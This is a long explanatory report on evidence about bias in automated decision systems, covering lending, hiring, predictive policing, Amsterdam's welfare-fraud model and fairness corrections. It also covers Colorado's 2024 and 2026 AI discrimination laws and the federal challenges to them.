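Better evidence comes from lending, where companies have deployed automated systems. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave loans to US small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government set loan sizes as a fixed share of payroll and guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders had no reason to worry about default. They had far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose whom to serve first.

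Partway through the programme, some small banks hired an outside company to automate the work. Black-owned businesses had received 4.4% of these banks' loans, and automation raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not automate. After the researchers accounted for loan size, location and other differences between businesses, the increase was 4.3 points. Automation seems to have helped partly by making small loans cheaper to process and by reaching places with few bank branches. Howell and colleagues think it also left less room for prejudice, because the effect was larger in areas with more hostility towards Black people, as shown by measures such as racist Google searches.

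A second test came from Lendio, an online marketplace that passed about 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned businesses than to others. There was no racial gap among the highly automated online lenders. A Black-owned business whose application went to a conventional lender was also 5.8 points more likely than others to end up with no loan from anyone.

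This is strong evidence that automating a decision can reduce a disparity. But the software checked things like income and payroll, and did not have to predict who would repay. It followed a fixed rule, as a clerk would, so its success is little evidence about risk scores built with machine learning.

The evidence is less favourable for mortgages, where lenders set interest rates as well as approve loans. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Latino and Black borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers of equal risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. On mortgages that government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae turned into securities, the gap was about as large at online "fintech" lenders as at other lenders. On mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, fintech lenders had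 a smaller gap in 2009–2015, and again in 2018–2019 for refinancing.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million applications from minority borrowers from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. Fintech lenders may therefore be fairer than their competitors when deciding who gets a loan, but no fairer when deciding what to charge. One possible explanation is that pricing software can charge more to people who are unlikely to compare offers, regardless of how likely they are to repay.

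### Two ways to screen résumés

In hiring, whether an algorithm discriminates more than people do can depend on which algorithm a company chooses. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used records of past applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large US company, where recruiters had read the résumés and chosen whom to interview. The researchers simulated what would have happened if either of two algorithms had chosen instead.

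The standard model picked the applicants who seemed most likely to get and accept a job offer if interviewed. The exploring model also gave extra weight to unfamiliar kinds of applicant, because interviewing them would provide more new information. Suppose one applicant resembles many past candidates, and her estimated chance of being hired is 30%, give or take 2 points. Another has an unusual background, and his estimate is 27%, give or take 10 points. The standard model ranks her higher, but the exploring model ranks him higher because it compares the tops of the two ranges, 32% and 37%. Interviewing him improves later predictions about people like him, whether or not he is hired.

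| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of applicants chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of those chosen who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models chose better candidates than the recruiters and picked more women. But the standard model cut the share of Black and Hispanic candidates by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model's inputs, it still picked more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

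The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants would have done in interviews they never had. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from similar applicants who did get interviews. They checked these estimates using the company's random assignment of résumés to screeners, some of whom were more lenient than others. Applicants who got through only because they had a lenient screener did no worse later, which suggests that the stricter screeners weren't spotting anything the data had missed.

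A weakness of the study is that the label, getting hired, depends on the company's interviewers, so a model could learn to pick candidates they like without finding better workers. Li and colleagues had job ratings and promotion records for a small number of employees. Both models' scores matched these records better than a third model's scores did, and that third model imitated the recruiters. This is somewhat reassuring, though the records cover only people the company hired.

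These recruiters were also easy to outperform. Among interviewed applicants, how strongly recruiters favoured someone had almost no relationship to whether the company hired that person. A company with better recruiters would gain less from either model. Bommasani and colleagues' pymetrics records come from real hiring, but they don't show how recruiters would have judged the same applicants.

### When predictions shape the next records

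These comparisons mostly cover one round of decisions, but a model's decisions affect the data it later learns from. If a hiring model rates people from a certain background too low and rarely picks them, it gets little data that would correct the error. Police software can have the opposite problem, because officers find crime in the places where the software sends them.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain the problem with a simple model. A town has one officer and two districts, North and South. On any visit, the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in North and an 11% chance in South. Each morning, software sends the officer to a district picked at random, with probability equal to that district's share of all recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds is added to the records.

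Ideally, South would get 11 patrols for every 10 in North, or 52.4% of all patrols. Suppose the districts start with equal records. The table shows the share of newly found crimes that will come from South, on average, as its share of the records grows.

| South's share of records and patrols | South's share of newly found crimes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 70% | 72.0% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

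South's share of new crimes is always higher than its share of patrols, so patrols keep shifting towards it, even after the software reaches the right split. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer will go only to South. If the two districts had exactly the same crime rate, the software would not detect that either. The long-run split would depend on luck and on how many crimes each district's records held at the start.

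However, this shift can take a very long time. With crime rates as close as 10% and 11%, South's records would have to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of North's records to South's fell by half. The shift is faster if the crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records.

PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used, discards old records. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California. They used public health data to estimate where drug users lived, and assumed that police would find more drug crime wherever PredPol sent them. Ensign and colleagues write that PredPol's predictions in the simulation moved far from the estimated crime rates, and that it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes those neighbourhoods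 as predominantly Black.

Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data in their own model and compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. A fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but when the records contained only crimes that police themselves had found, the model eventually sent all the patrols there.

### How to stop the loop

Crime reports from residents make the loop much weaker, because residents can call the police even when no officer is nearby. If reports count as much as police discoveries and match the true crime rates, South will settle at 53.6% of patrols by Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 52.4%. If South's crime rate were 20%, it would get 73.2% when it should get 66.7%. Reports therefore keep one district from getting all the patrols, but the error grows as the districts' crime rates differ more. In simulations, PredPol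 itself still seemed vulnerable to the loop even when it received many reports. Real reports also match true crime rates less closely than the formula assumes here, because people in some areas are less willing to call the police.

The software can also account for how often police visited each district. Suppose that over 1,000 days the officer makes 700 visits to South and finds 77 crimes, and makes 300 visits to North and finds 30. South has 72% of the crimes found, but dividing crimes by visits gives the true rates, 11% in South and 10% in North.

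Ensign and colleagues' correction has much the same effect. It keeps each crime that police discover with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Here it would keep 30% of the 77 crimes from South, or about 23, and 70% of the 30 from North, or 21. South's share of the crimes kept is then 52.4%, which is correct. In simulations, filtering the records this way without changing PredPol itself brought its predictions close to the right split on average, though they still varied a lot.

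PredPol learns from the number of recorded incidents, which rises when police spend more time in a place, so its errors work against heavily policed areas. The bias can reverse when a model instead predicts how often searches succeed.

The correction assumes that police notice and record crimes equally well in every district. If officers write down minor offences in South and ignore them in North, the number of crimes per visit will also be wrong. Police can also create a feedback loop without software, for example if a chief sends officers wherever they made the most arrests last month. Neither simulation compared PredPol with a chief's own choices. The results are a good reason not to allocate patrols by arrest counts, but they don't show that software allocates patrols worse than people do.

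### When people work with a model

Many organisations use a model to advise people, who still make the final decision. The person might catch the model's mistakes, but may also pick up its biases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants. People who interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, and the effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other. Glickman and Sharot say this was because the AI systems tended to exaggerate the biases they had learned, and because people regarded an AI system differently from another person. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

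If the same happens at work, a company can't treat a human reviewer as an independent check on its software. Training the next version on the reviewer's decisions might also make the problem worse. Experienced judges or recruiters may be harder to influence than participants in an experiment, but they also have limited time for each case. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé.

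Arnold and colleagues reviewed several studies of officials who use algorithms and report that the tools sometimes improved accuracy or reduced racial disparities and sometimes did not. The New York simulations assume that courts would follow the algorithm in every case. If judges responded to it differently for different groups, as may have happened in Kentucky, the predicted benefits could shrink or disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a court could at least record each override, so that investigators could see where the judge had departed from the algorithm.

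### Which decisions to take away from people

Human judges vary widely, even within one court system. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct, as reported in Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Arnold and colleagues found larger racial gaps among stricter judges and among those who saw fewer Black defendants. An algorithm could therefore improve on some judges and do worse than others, and a comparison with the average judge would hide this. A court might do better to use the algorithm only for the judges who do worst, if it can identify them reliably.

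The case for replacing people is strongest when a decision should follow a fixed rule and human discretion mainly allows prejudice to affect the outcome. The pandemic loans fit that description, and the evidence came from real applications. Bail decisions require a prediction, and the simulated algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail but treated defendants of equal risk less equally than the judges did. A city could reasonably favour that algorithm if it cares most about how many people it jails, but it should want the corrected version or none if it cares most about equal treatment. A company buying a résumé-screening model would need to know which kind it was getting before it could expect any improvement for Black and Hispanic applicants.

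Even when decisions are fully automated, people still use their discretion to choose the label, the inputs and the threshold. Their mistakes affect everyone who applies, but are easier to examine and correct than a loan officer's prejudice if the company has kept the records and lets someone see them.

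## What happened when remedies were tried

Developers who find a disparity in a model can change its training data, its training method, or its outputs.

One way to change the data is reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Suppose a city's welfare records cover 100 applicants with Western nationalities and 100 with non-Western ones, and investigators found problems with 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. If the city counts each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50 problem cases. The city then swaps the two weights for applicants without problems, so each group keeps its original size. A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

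In training, developers can add a penalty for disparity to the program's goal, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose one lending model would earn $100,000 with a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates, and another would earn $94,000 with a gap of 5. If each point of the gap costs $100, the first model scores $98,000 and the second $93,500, so the program selects the first. At $500 a point, the scores are $90,000 and $91,500, so it selects the second.

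Developers can also adjust a finished model's outputs. The "reject option" method keeps confident predictions and sets uncertain ones according to group. For example, a college that predicts which students will finish their courses might take everyone with an estimated chance between 40% and 60%, count those from a disadvantaged group as likely to finish, and count the rest as at risk.

None of these methods changes the label. In the hospital software, changing the label removed most of the excess illness among Black patients.

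### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model that later screened real welfare applicants. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, though a flag does not mean refusal. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

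Amsterdam officials had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or their children, of childcare benefit fraud. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, limited it to 15 inputs, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own data.

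Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much the fairness result depended on that choice of measure.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
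| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants about 30% worse by the city's measure, shown in the second row, and about 70% worse among people with nothing to investigate. The figures imply that roughly 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones did warrant investigation, so the non-Dutch group had proportionally fewer people whom the model could wrongly flag. Even if the city had equalised its measure at 15% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one.

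In 2022 the city ran the model on past applications, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they erred in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

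This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model simply copies the people it replaces. Smart Check was trained on the results of 3,400 past investigations, not on caseworkers' choices about whom to investigate. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal can arise from this kind of training, though it is only one possible explanation.

After reweighting, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared on the old applications, and in the city's tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The gap in how often a flag was wrong also grew, as one would expect from the impossibility results.

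### What the live pilot showed

The corrected model then screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding real problems.

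The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the algorithm, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias." The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Poor method caused part of the problem. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people they screened. A threshold that suited the training cases was therefore likely to flag too many new applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but it is not clear that it would also have fixed the reversal of the bias, which may have happened because the weights fitted the earlier applicants too closely.

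Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, a difference at least that large would arise by luck about one time in nine. (These numbers are invented, and a higher rate of wrongful flags would make luck a less likely explanation.)

The pilot is good evidence that a correction can succeed on old cases and fail on new ones, so a developer has to repeat the test whenever the applicants or the model change. But one failed attempt, with a small training set and a badly chosen threshold, does not show that a fair version is impossible.

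Some critics thought the city had chosen the wrong problem. In 2022, a council representing welfare recipients asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing errors by nationality could still leave migrant women, or those in particular districts, worse off. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

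Supporters of the distinct-risk view can fairly claim that their safeguards worked. Testing by group and running a limited pilot could not make the model fair, but they exposed the fault within months and gave Amsterdam the evidence it needed to stop. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

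### Correcting a model someone else controls

Amsterdam could retrain its model because it had built it. Many public bodies buy their models and can adjust only the scores. *Fairness Theatre* reports what happened when researchers tested six ways of adjusting the scores of an early warning system, which identifies college students who are unlikely to finish so that advisers can offer them help. The researchers could not experiment on the real product, so they trained a stand-in on 15 years of records from a public college in Ontario and treated it as if it were a vendor's model whose workings they could not see or change.

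Such a system can fail to flag a struggling student, who then never appears on an adviser's list, or it can flag a student who is doing well and waste the adviser's time. Two of the corrections had very different effects on these errors:

| | No correction | Equal accuracy for successful students | Equal share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling women missed | 56.1% | 83.7% | 12.1% |
| Struggling men missed | 40.6% | 73.4% | 11.8% |
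| Successful women flagged | 3.4% | 0.2% | 40.7% |
| Successful men flagged | 6.9% | 0.5% | 36.5% |

The first correction made the system recognise successful men and women equally often by predicting success for almost everyone, so most struggling students were no longer flagged. The researchers call this fairness theatre, because an administrator who looked only at the chosen measure would have seen an improvement. The second correction flagged about half of each group. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

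Two other corrections helped the wrong group because the researchers had programmed them to treat the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students that the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

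When the researchers instead treated the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged, one of the two corrections changed nothing. The other, the reject option method, cut the gap in predicted success from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it also raised the share of struggling domestic students who were missed from 43.8% to 49.9%. The word "disadvantaged" is confusing here, because a student who is predicted to succeed can miss out on help.

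The other two corrections made little difference. None of the six reliably helped students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with those who had not answered. The test data included only 42 of these students, too few for most methods to learn from.

The mistake about group size came from poor method, and a college that knew its students could avoid it. The trade-off between missed students and wasted appointments is harder to avoid, because the college learns nothing new about who is struggling by moving people on or off a list. Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity leads to much the same conclusion about adjusting scores without improving them.

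The label was a more basic problem. It counted students who ran out of money, transferred or failed their courses as the same kind of failure, although they need different help or none. A buyer who can adjust only the outputs cannot separate these groups, but someone able to change the label and the inputs could do more. The study also could not show how the corrected lists would affect students, because no adviser acted on them.

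### When a fair lending rule hurts borrowers

A correction can work as its designers intended and still harm people later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed how this could happen in lending. In the paper's simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay a loan and falls by 150 if they default. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), so the score rises on average only when p is above two thirds.

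If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money on average only when the borrower's chance of repaying is above 80%. On average, lending to someone with a 70% chance therefore loses the bank money but helps the borrower, while lending to someone with a 50% chance hurts both.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. A bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

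| Members who get loans | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 points |
| 40 | +12.0 points |
| 60 | +4.5 points |
| 80 | −3.0 points |

Suppose a bank that cares only about profit lends to 20 people in a small group. A rule that made it lend to 40 would help the group. But if the bank also lends to 80% of a much larger, better-off group, a rule requiring equal lending rates would lead it to lend to nearly 80% of both, because refusing good customers in the large group would cost it more than making some bad loans in the small one. The small group would get many more loans, but its average credit score would fall.

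Liu and colleagues applied their model to about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal lending rates across groups lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and the same rule did not lower their scores. A different rule, which gives loans to equal shares of the people in each group who would repay, did not lower their scores in either case, though in theory it could. It can also lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

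Liu and colleagues found, however, that such fairness rules are more likely to help when a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, a common complaint about credit scores. They also suggest a more direct approach: the bank decides how much profit to give up, then chooses the lending rate that raises the group's scores most. This requires a good estimate of how a loan affects a borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a way to avoid assuming that effect in advance by using data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, such as how much they saved.

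### What later lending simulations found

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found that a fairer policy can eventually cost the lender less too. Lending to an applicant just below the bank's break-even point is only slightly unprofitable, and if the applicant repays, the bank has a better customer next time. When this later gain outweighs the initial loss, a bank that gives fairness little or no weight could have done at least as well with a fairer policy.

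This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result because it concerns modest increases in lending near the bank's threshold. In the example above, increasing the number of loans from 20 to 40 helped the group, but increasing it to 80 hurt them. The conditions are also stricter if the rule closes the gap partly by rejecting more of the better-off group, since the bank may then lose good customers.

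Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging success by the lender's results. A lender that aims to classify people accurately can benefit when a borrower it was unsure about defaults, because that person then becomes an obvious one to refuse. The lender makes fewer errors even though the borrower is worse off.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) added the possibility that people who see their group rejected may stop applying. In the simulation, the lender soon satisfied a rule requiring equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, and the rule then stopped affecting the lender's choices. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the rule instead penalised the gap in wealth, the gap closed, nearly everyone got a loan, and the lender kept two thirds of the maximum profit.

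However, borrowers who default in this simulation lose no wealth, so lending too freely cannot cause the harm that Liu and colleagues described. This may make a generous policy look better than it is. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also reports that, in simulation, rules designed for a single round of decisions fail to keep lending fair over time.

The disagreement is largely about how a loan affects the person who gets it, and none of these simulations can settle that. Palit and colleagues point out that a live experiment would mean using rules the lender expects to harm people, which would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending law. A bank could still follow the finances of accepted and rejected applicants near its existing threshold.

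### Changing how institutions use predictions

Supporters of the structural view would rather change the institution, or at least use its predictions to help people. The best example so far is the Pennsylvania court programme that Mayson describes. However, Mayson's figures compare participants with non-participants, not racial groups, so they do not show whether the programme reduced racial disparities.

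College early warning systems already use predictions to offer students support, but their good purpose does not ensure that they help. *Fairness Theatre* cites only limited evidence that this support reduces dropout. Whether the list of flagged students is fair matters much less if advisers have nothing useful to offer them.

There is even less evidence on what happens when a system is withdrawn. When Amsterdam stopped its pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to Pulitzer Center. So there is no published evaluation of whether wrongful investigations were spread more equally across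 groups after the withdrawal. Rotterdam suspended its welfare model and other Dutch cities dropped an older scorecard, but the accounts of those cases don't give figures for later disparities either.

University admissions offer better evidence of what happens when an institution changes its rules, though no algorithm was involved. California ended race-based affirmative action at its public universities and instead guaranteed places to the top students in each district. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, cite a study by Bleemer which found that under-represented minorities then completed fewer degrees and earned less after university. They argue that many technical corrections, like "colour-blind" policies, fail because they treat a decision as neutral and leave the surrounding inequality in place. The comparison fits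 a model with race deleted from its inputs better than methods like the reject option, which openly use group membership.

Institutional reform can have unwanted effects. Keswani and Celis recall that after US courts ordered the desegregation of public schools, white families in the South set up private ones, and many qualified Black teachers lost their jobs. So a reformed institution needs the same follow-up as a corrected model. Amsterdam, for example, could again have staff recheck a sample of applications without consequences for the applicants, including some that caseworkers had passed, and compare the errors for each group with those from before the pilot.

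## How laws and AI risk frameworks treat discrimination

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias because city officials chose to. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies to take similar precautions, but it repealed that requirement in 2026, before it took effect.

### Colorado's first law

The 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions in areas such as jobs, education and health care. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination." The statute defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as age, race or disability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Deployers also had to adopt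 a risk management policy, complete impact assessments and review their systems every year.

This is close to what supporters of the distinct-risk view want. The best argument for it is that a company that must assess its model in advance may find a fault before the model rejects anyone, whereas rejected applicants seldom learn enough to sue under ordinary discrimination law. Reasonable care is also a lenient standard, because a company that tested its model sensibly and still missed something would have had a defence.

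Industry critics opposed Colorado's AI law from the start, and the legislature could not agree on how to amend it. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that a special session in August 2025 only delayed the law, from February to 30 June 2026. One difficult question was who should be liable when a purchased system discriminates. Governor Jared Polis's working group proposed holding the developer liable if the customer had used the system as designed, and the customer liable otherwise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

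### The lawsuit against it

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. The company argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to retrain or constrain Grok to express the state's views on fairness. It also said that the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care" were too vague, and that a state could not regulate systems built and used elsewhere just because they affected one Colorado resident.

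The free speech argument is stronger for a chatbot that discusses racial justice than for software that scores loan applications. The law was mainly about the second kind of system, although a company can also use a chatbot to screen applicants.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. This was the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint made two claims, both based only on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

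The department first argued that the law compelled discrimination. If a company can be liable because its results differ by race, it will adjust its system until they no longer differ. Where places are limited, as in hiring, raising one group's chances lowers another's. In its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department said companies would feel this pressure "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness."

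The second claim concerned an exemption from the law's definition of discrimination for using AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The Justice Department (2026) described this as a carveout for discriminatory algorithms. That description seems broader than the text, since a company can expand its pool by advertising in more places without favoring anyone by race. But the wording did not clearly limit companies to such methods.

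Colorado had a reasonable answer to the first claim. The law's definition covered only *unlawful* differences, so a lender with an accurate model could have relied on the business-need defence instead of equalising its approvals. The department's best reply is that few companies would wait for a court to accept that defence when adjusting the numbers is cheaper than a lawsuit. The law never operated long enough to show how many would have made that adjustment.

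### Whether preventing disparities requires false outputs

President Trump had made a related argument in Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025. He wrote that Colorado's law might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differences between protected groups. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

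The FTC published its proposed explanation on 1 July 2026. Customers expect an AI system to give the best answer it can, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards another goal may be deceiving them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, a company might have to suppress a correct result to avoid a disparity under Colorado law, and complying would not be a defence to a federal deception claim. The FTC (2026) called such a law "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

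Suppose a hiring model gives one applicant a 70% chance of doing well and another a 60% chance, and both estimates are right. If the vendor fears liability and adds 10 points to the second score without telling the employer, the employer gets a false prediction. This is the strongest form of the federal argument, and it shares a premise with the accurate-records version of the reflection view.

But companies can reduce a disparity in other ways. The employer could leave both scores alone and interview both applicants. The vendor could look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, or change the label, as the makers of the hospital software did. Their old scores predicted spending accurately, so whether those scores were "truthful" depends on what a hospital thought they predicted.

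A law against disparities therefore requires false outputs only if the predictions are accurate for the purpose, no equally good model has a smaller disparity, and the law does not accept the business's justification. These conditions can all hold at once, but in far fewer cases than the executive order suggests.

Under the FTC's own theory, a company can also avoid deceiving customers by disclosing that its system puts legal compliance ahead of accuracy, because deception depends on what customers have been led to expect. In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, Steptoe interprets the proposal as allowing this if the disclosure is prominent and persistent. A vendor selling a screening tool to an employer could easily include the disclosure in the contract.

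It is also doubtful that the FTC can override a state law this way. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) objects that the executive order relies on states to yield to a policy statement, which lacks the force of a regulation. The letter quotes the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, criticising agencies that use such statements to announce rules without following the normal procedures.

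### The law Colorado passed instead

Colorado agreed to pause enforcement soon after the Justice Department intervened, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. Four days later legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new bill, called the old law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

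| | 2024 law (repealed) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Assessing the system | Risk policy, impact assessments and annual reviews | Not required |
| Before a decision | Notice to the person | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation and a chance to correct data and appeal | Explanation within 30 days and a chance to correct data and ask for human review |
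| Enforcement of these duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. After an adverse decision, a company must describe the technology's role in plain language. On request, it must identify the system and the kinds of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied that information. People can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

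The rules require human reviewers to have the training and authority to change the decision, and to look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. This addresses the risk that reviewers absorb the system's biases, though telling them not to defer may not prevent influence they don't notice. Companies have to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable."

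The new law gives individuals information about their own cases, which works well against unexplained decisions and mistaken records but is a poor way to find disparities between groups. A rejected applicant may confirm that every fact about her was correct without learning that the model rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. Companies must keep records for three years to show that they complied, but those records need not include comparisons between groups.

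Most of the law would not apply to several systems already discussed. It excludes advertising, so it would not cover Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. It exempts most medical providers and health insurers from its main duties, except when they make employment decisions, so those duties would not apply to the hospital software. An exemption for fraud prevention might apply to a welfare model like Amsterdam's.

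The law confirms that a person can still sue developers and deployers under Colorado's existing discrimination statutes, and that using an automated system does not excuse discrimination. Courts must assign each company its share of the fault, and a contract cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended or marketed.

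Insurers are a partial exception to Colorado's retreat. A separate state statute prohibits unfair discrimination by insurers through algorithms and predictive models, and the legislature left it in place.

Someone who thinks discrimination is mostly inherited from society could support this division, in which general law deals with the discrimination and AI law deals with how automation makes it harder to find out what happened. Supporters of the distinct-risk view would reply that general law depends on AI law here, because people can't use general law against a disparity that nobody has to measure.

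Arnold & Porter report that the FTC, too, objected in its July proposal. It acknowledged the changes but said the new liability provisions still pressure developers to alter outputs. Yet the new law drops both the duty and the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had attacked. Any remaining pressure comes largely from discrimination statutes that also apply to paper questionnaires, so the FTC's objection is now hard to distinguish from an objection to those statutes.

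### What applies from January 2027

The new law covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by that date. His office published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), the August draft set out when a system "materially influences" a decision and extended obligations to "midstream" developers.

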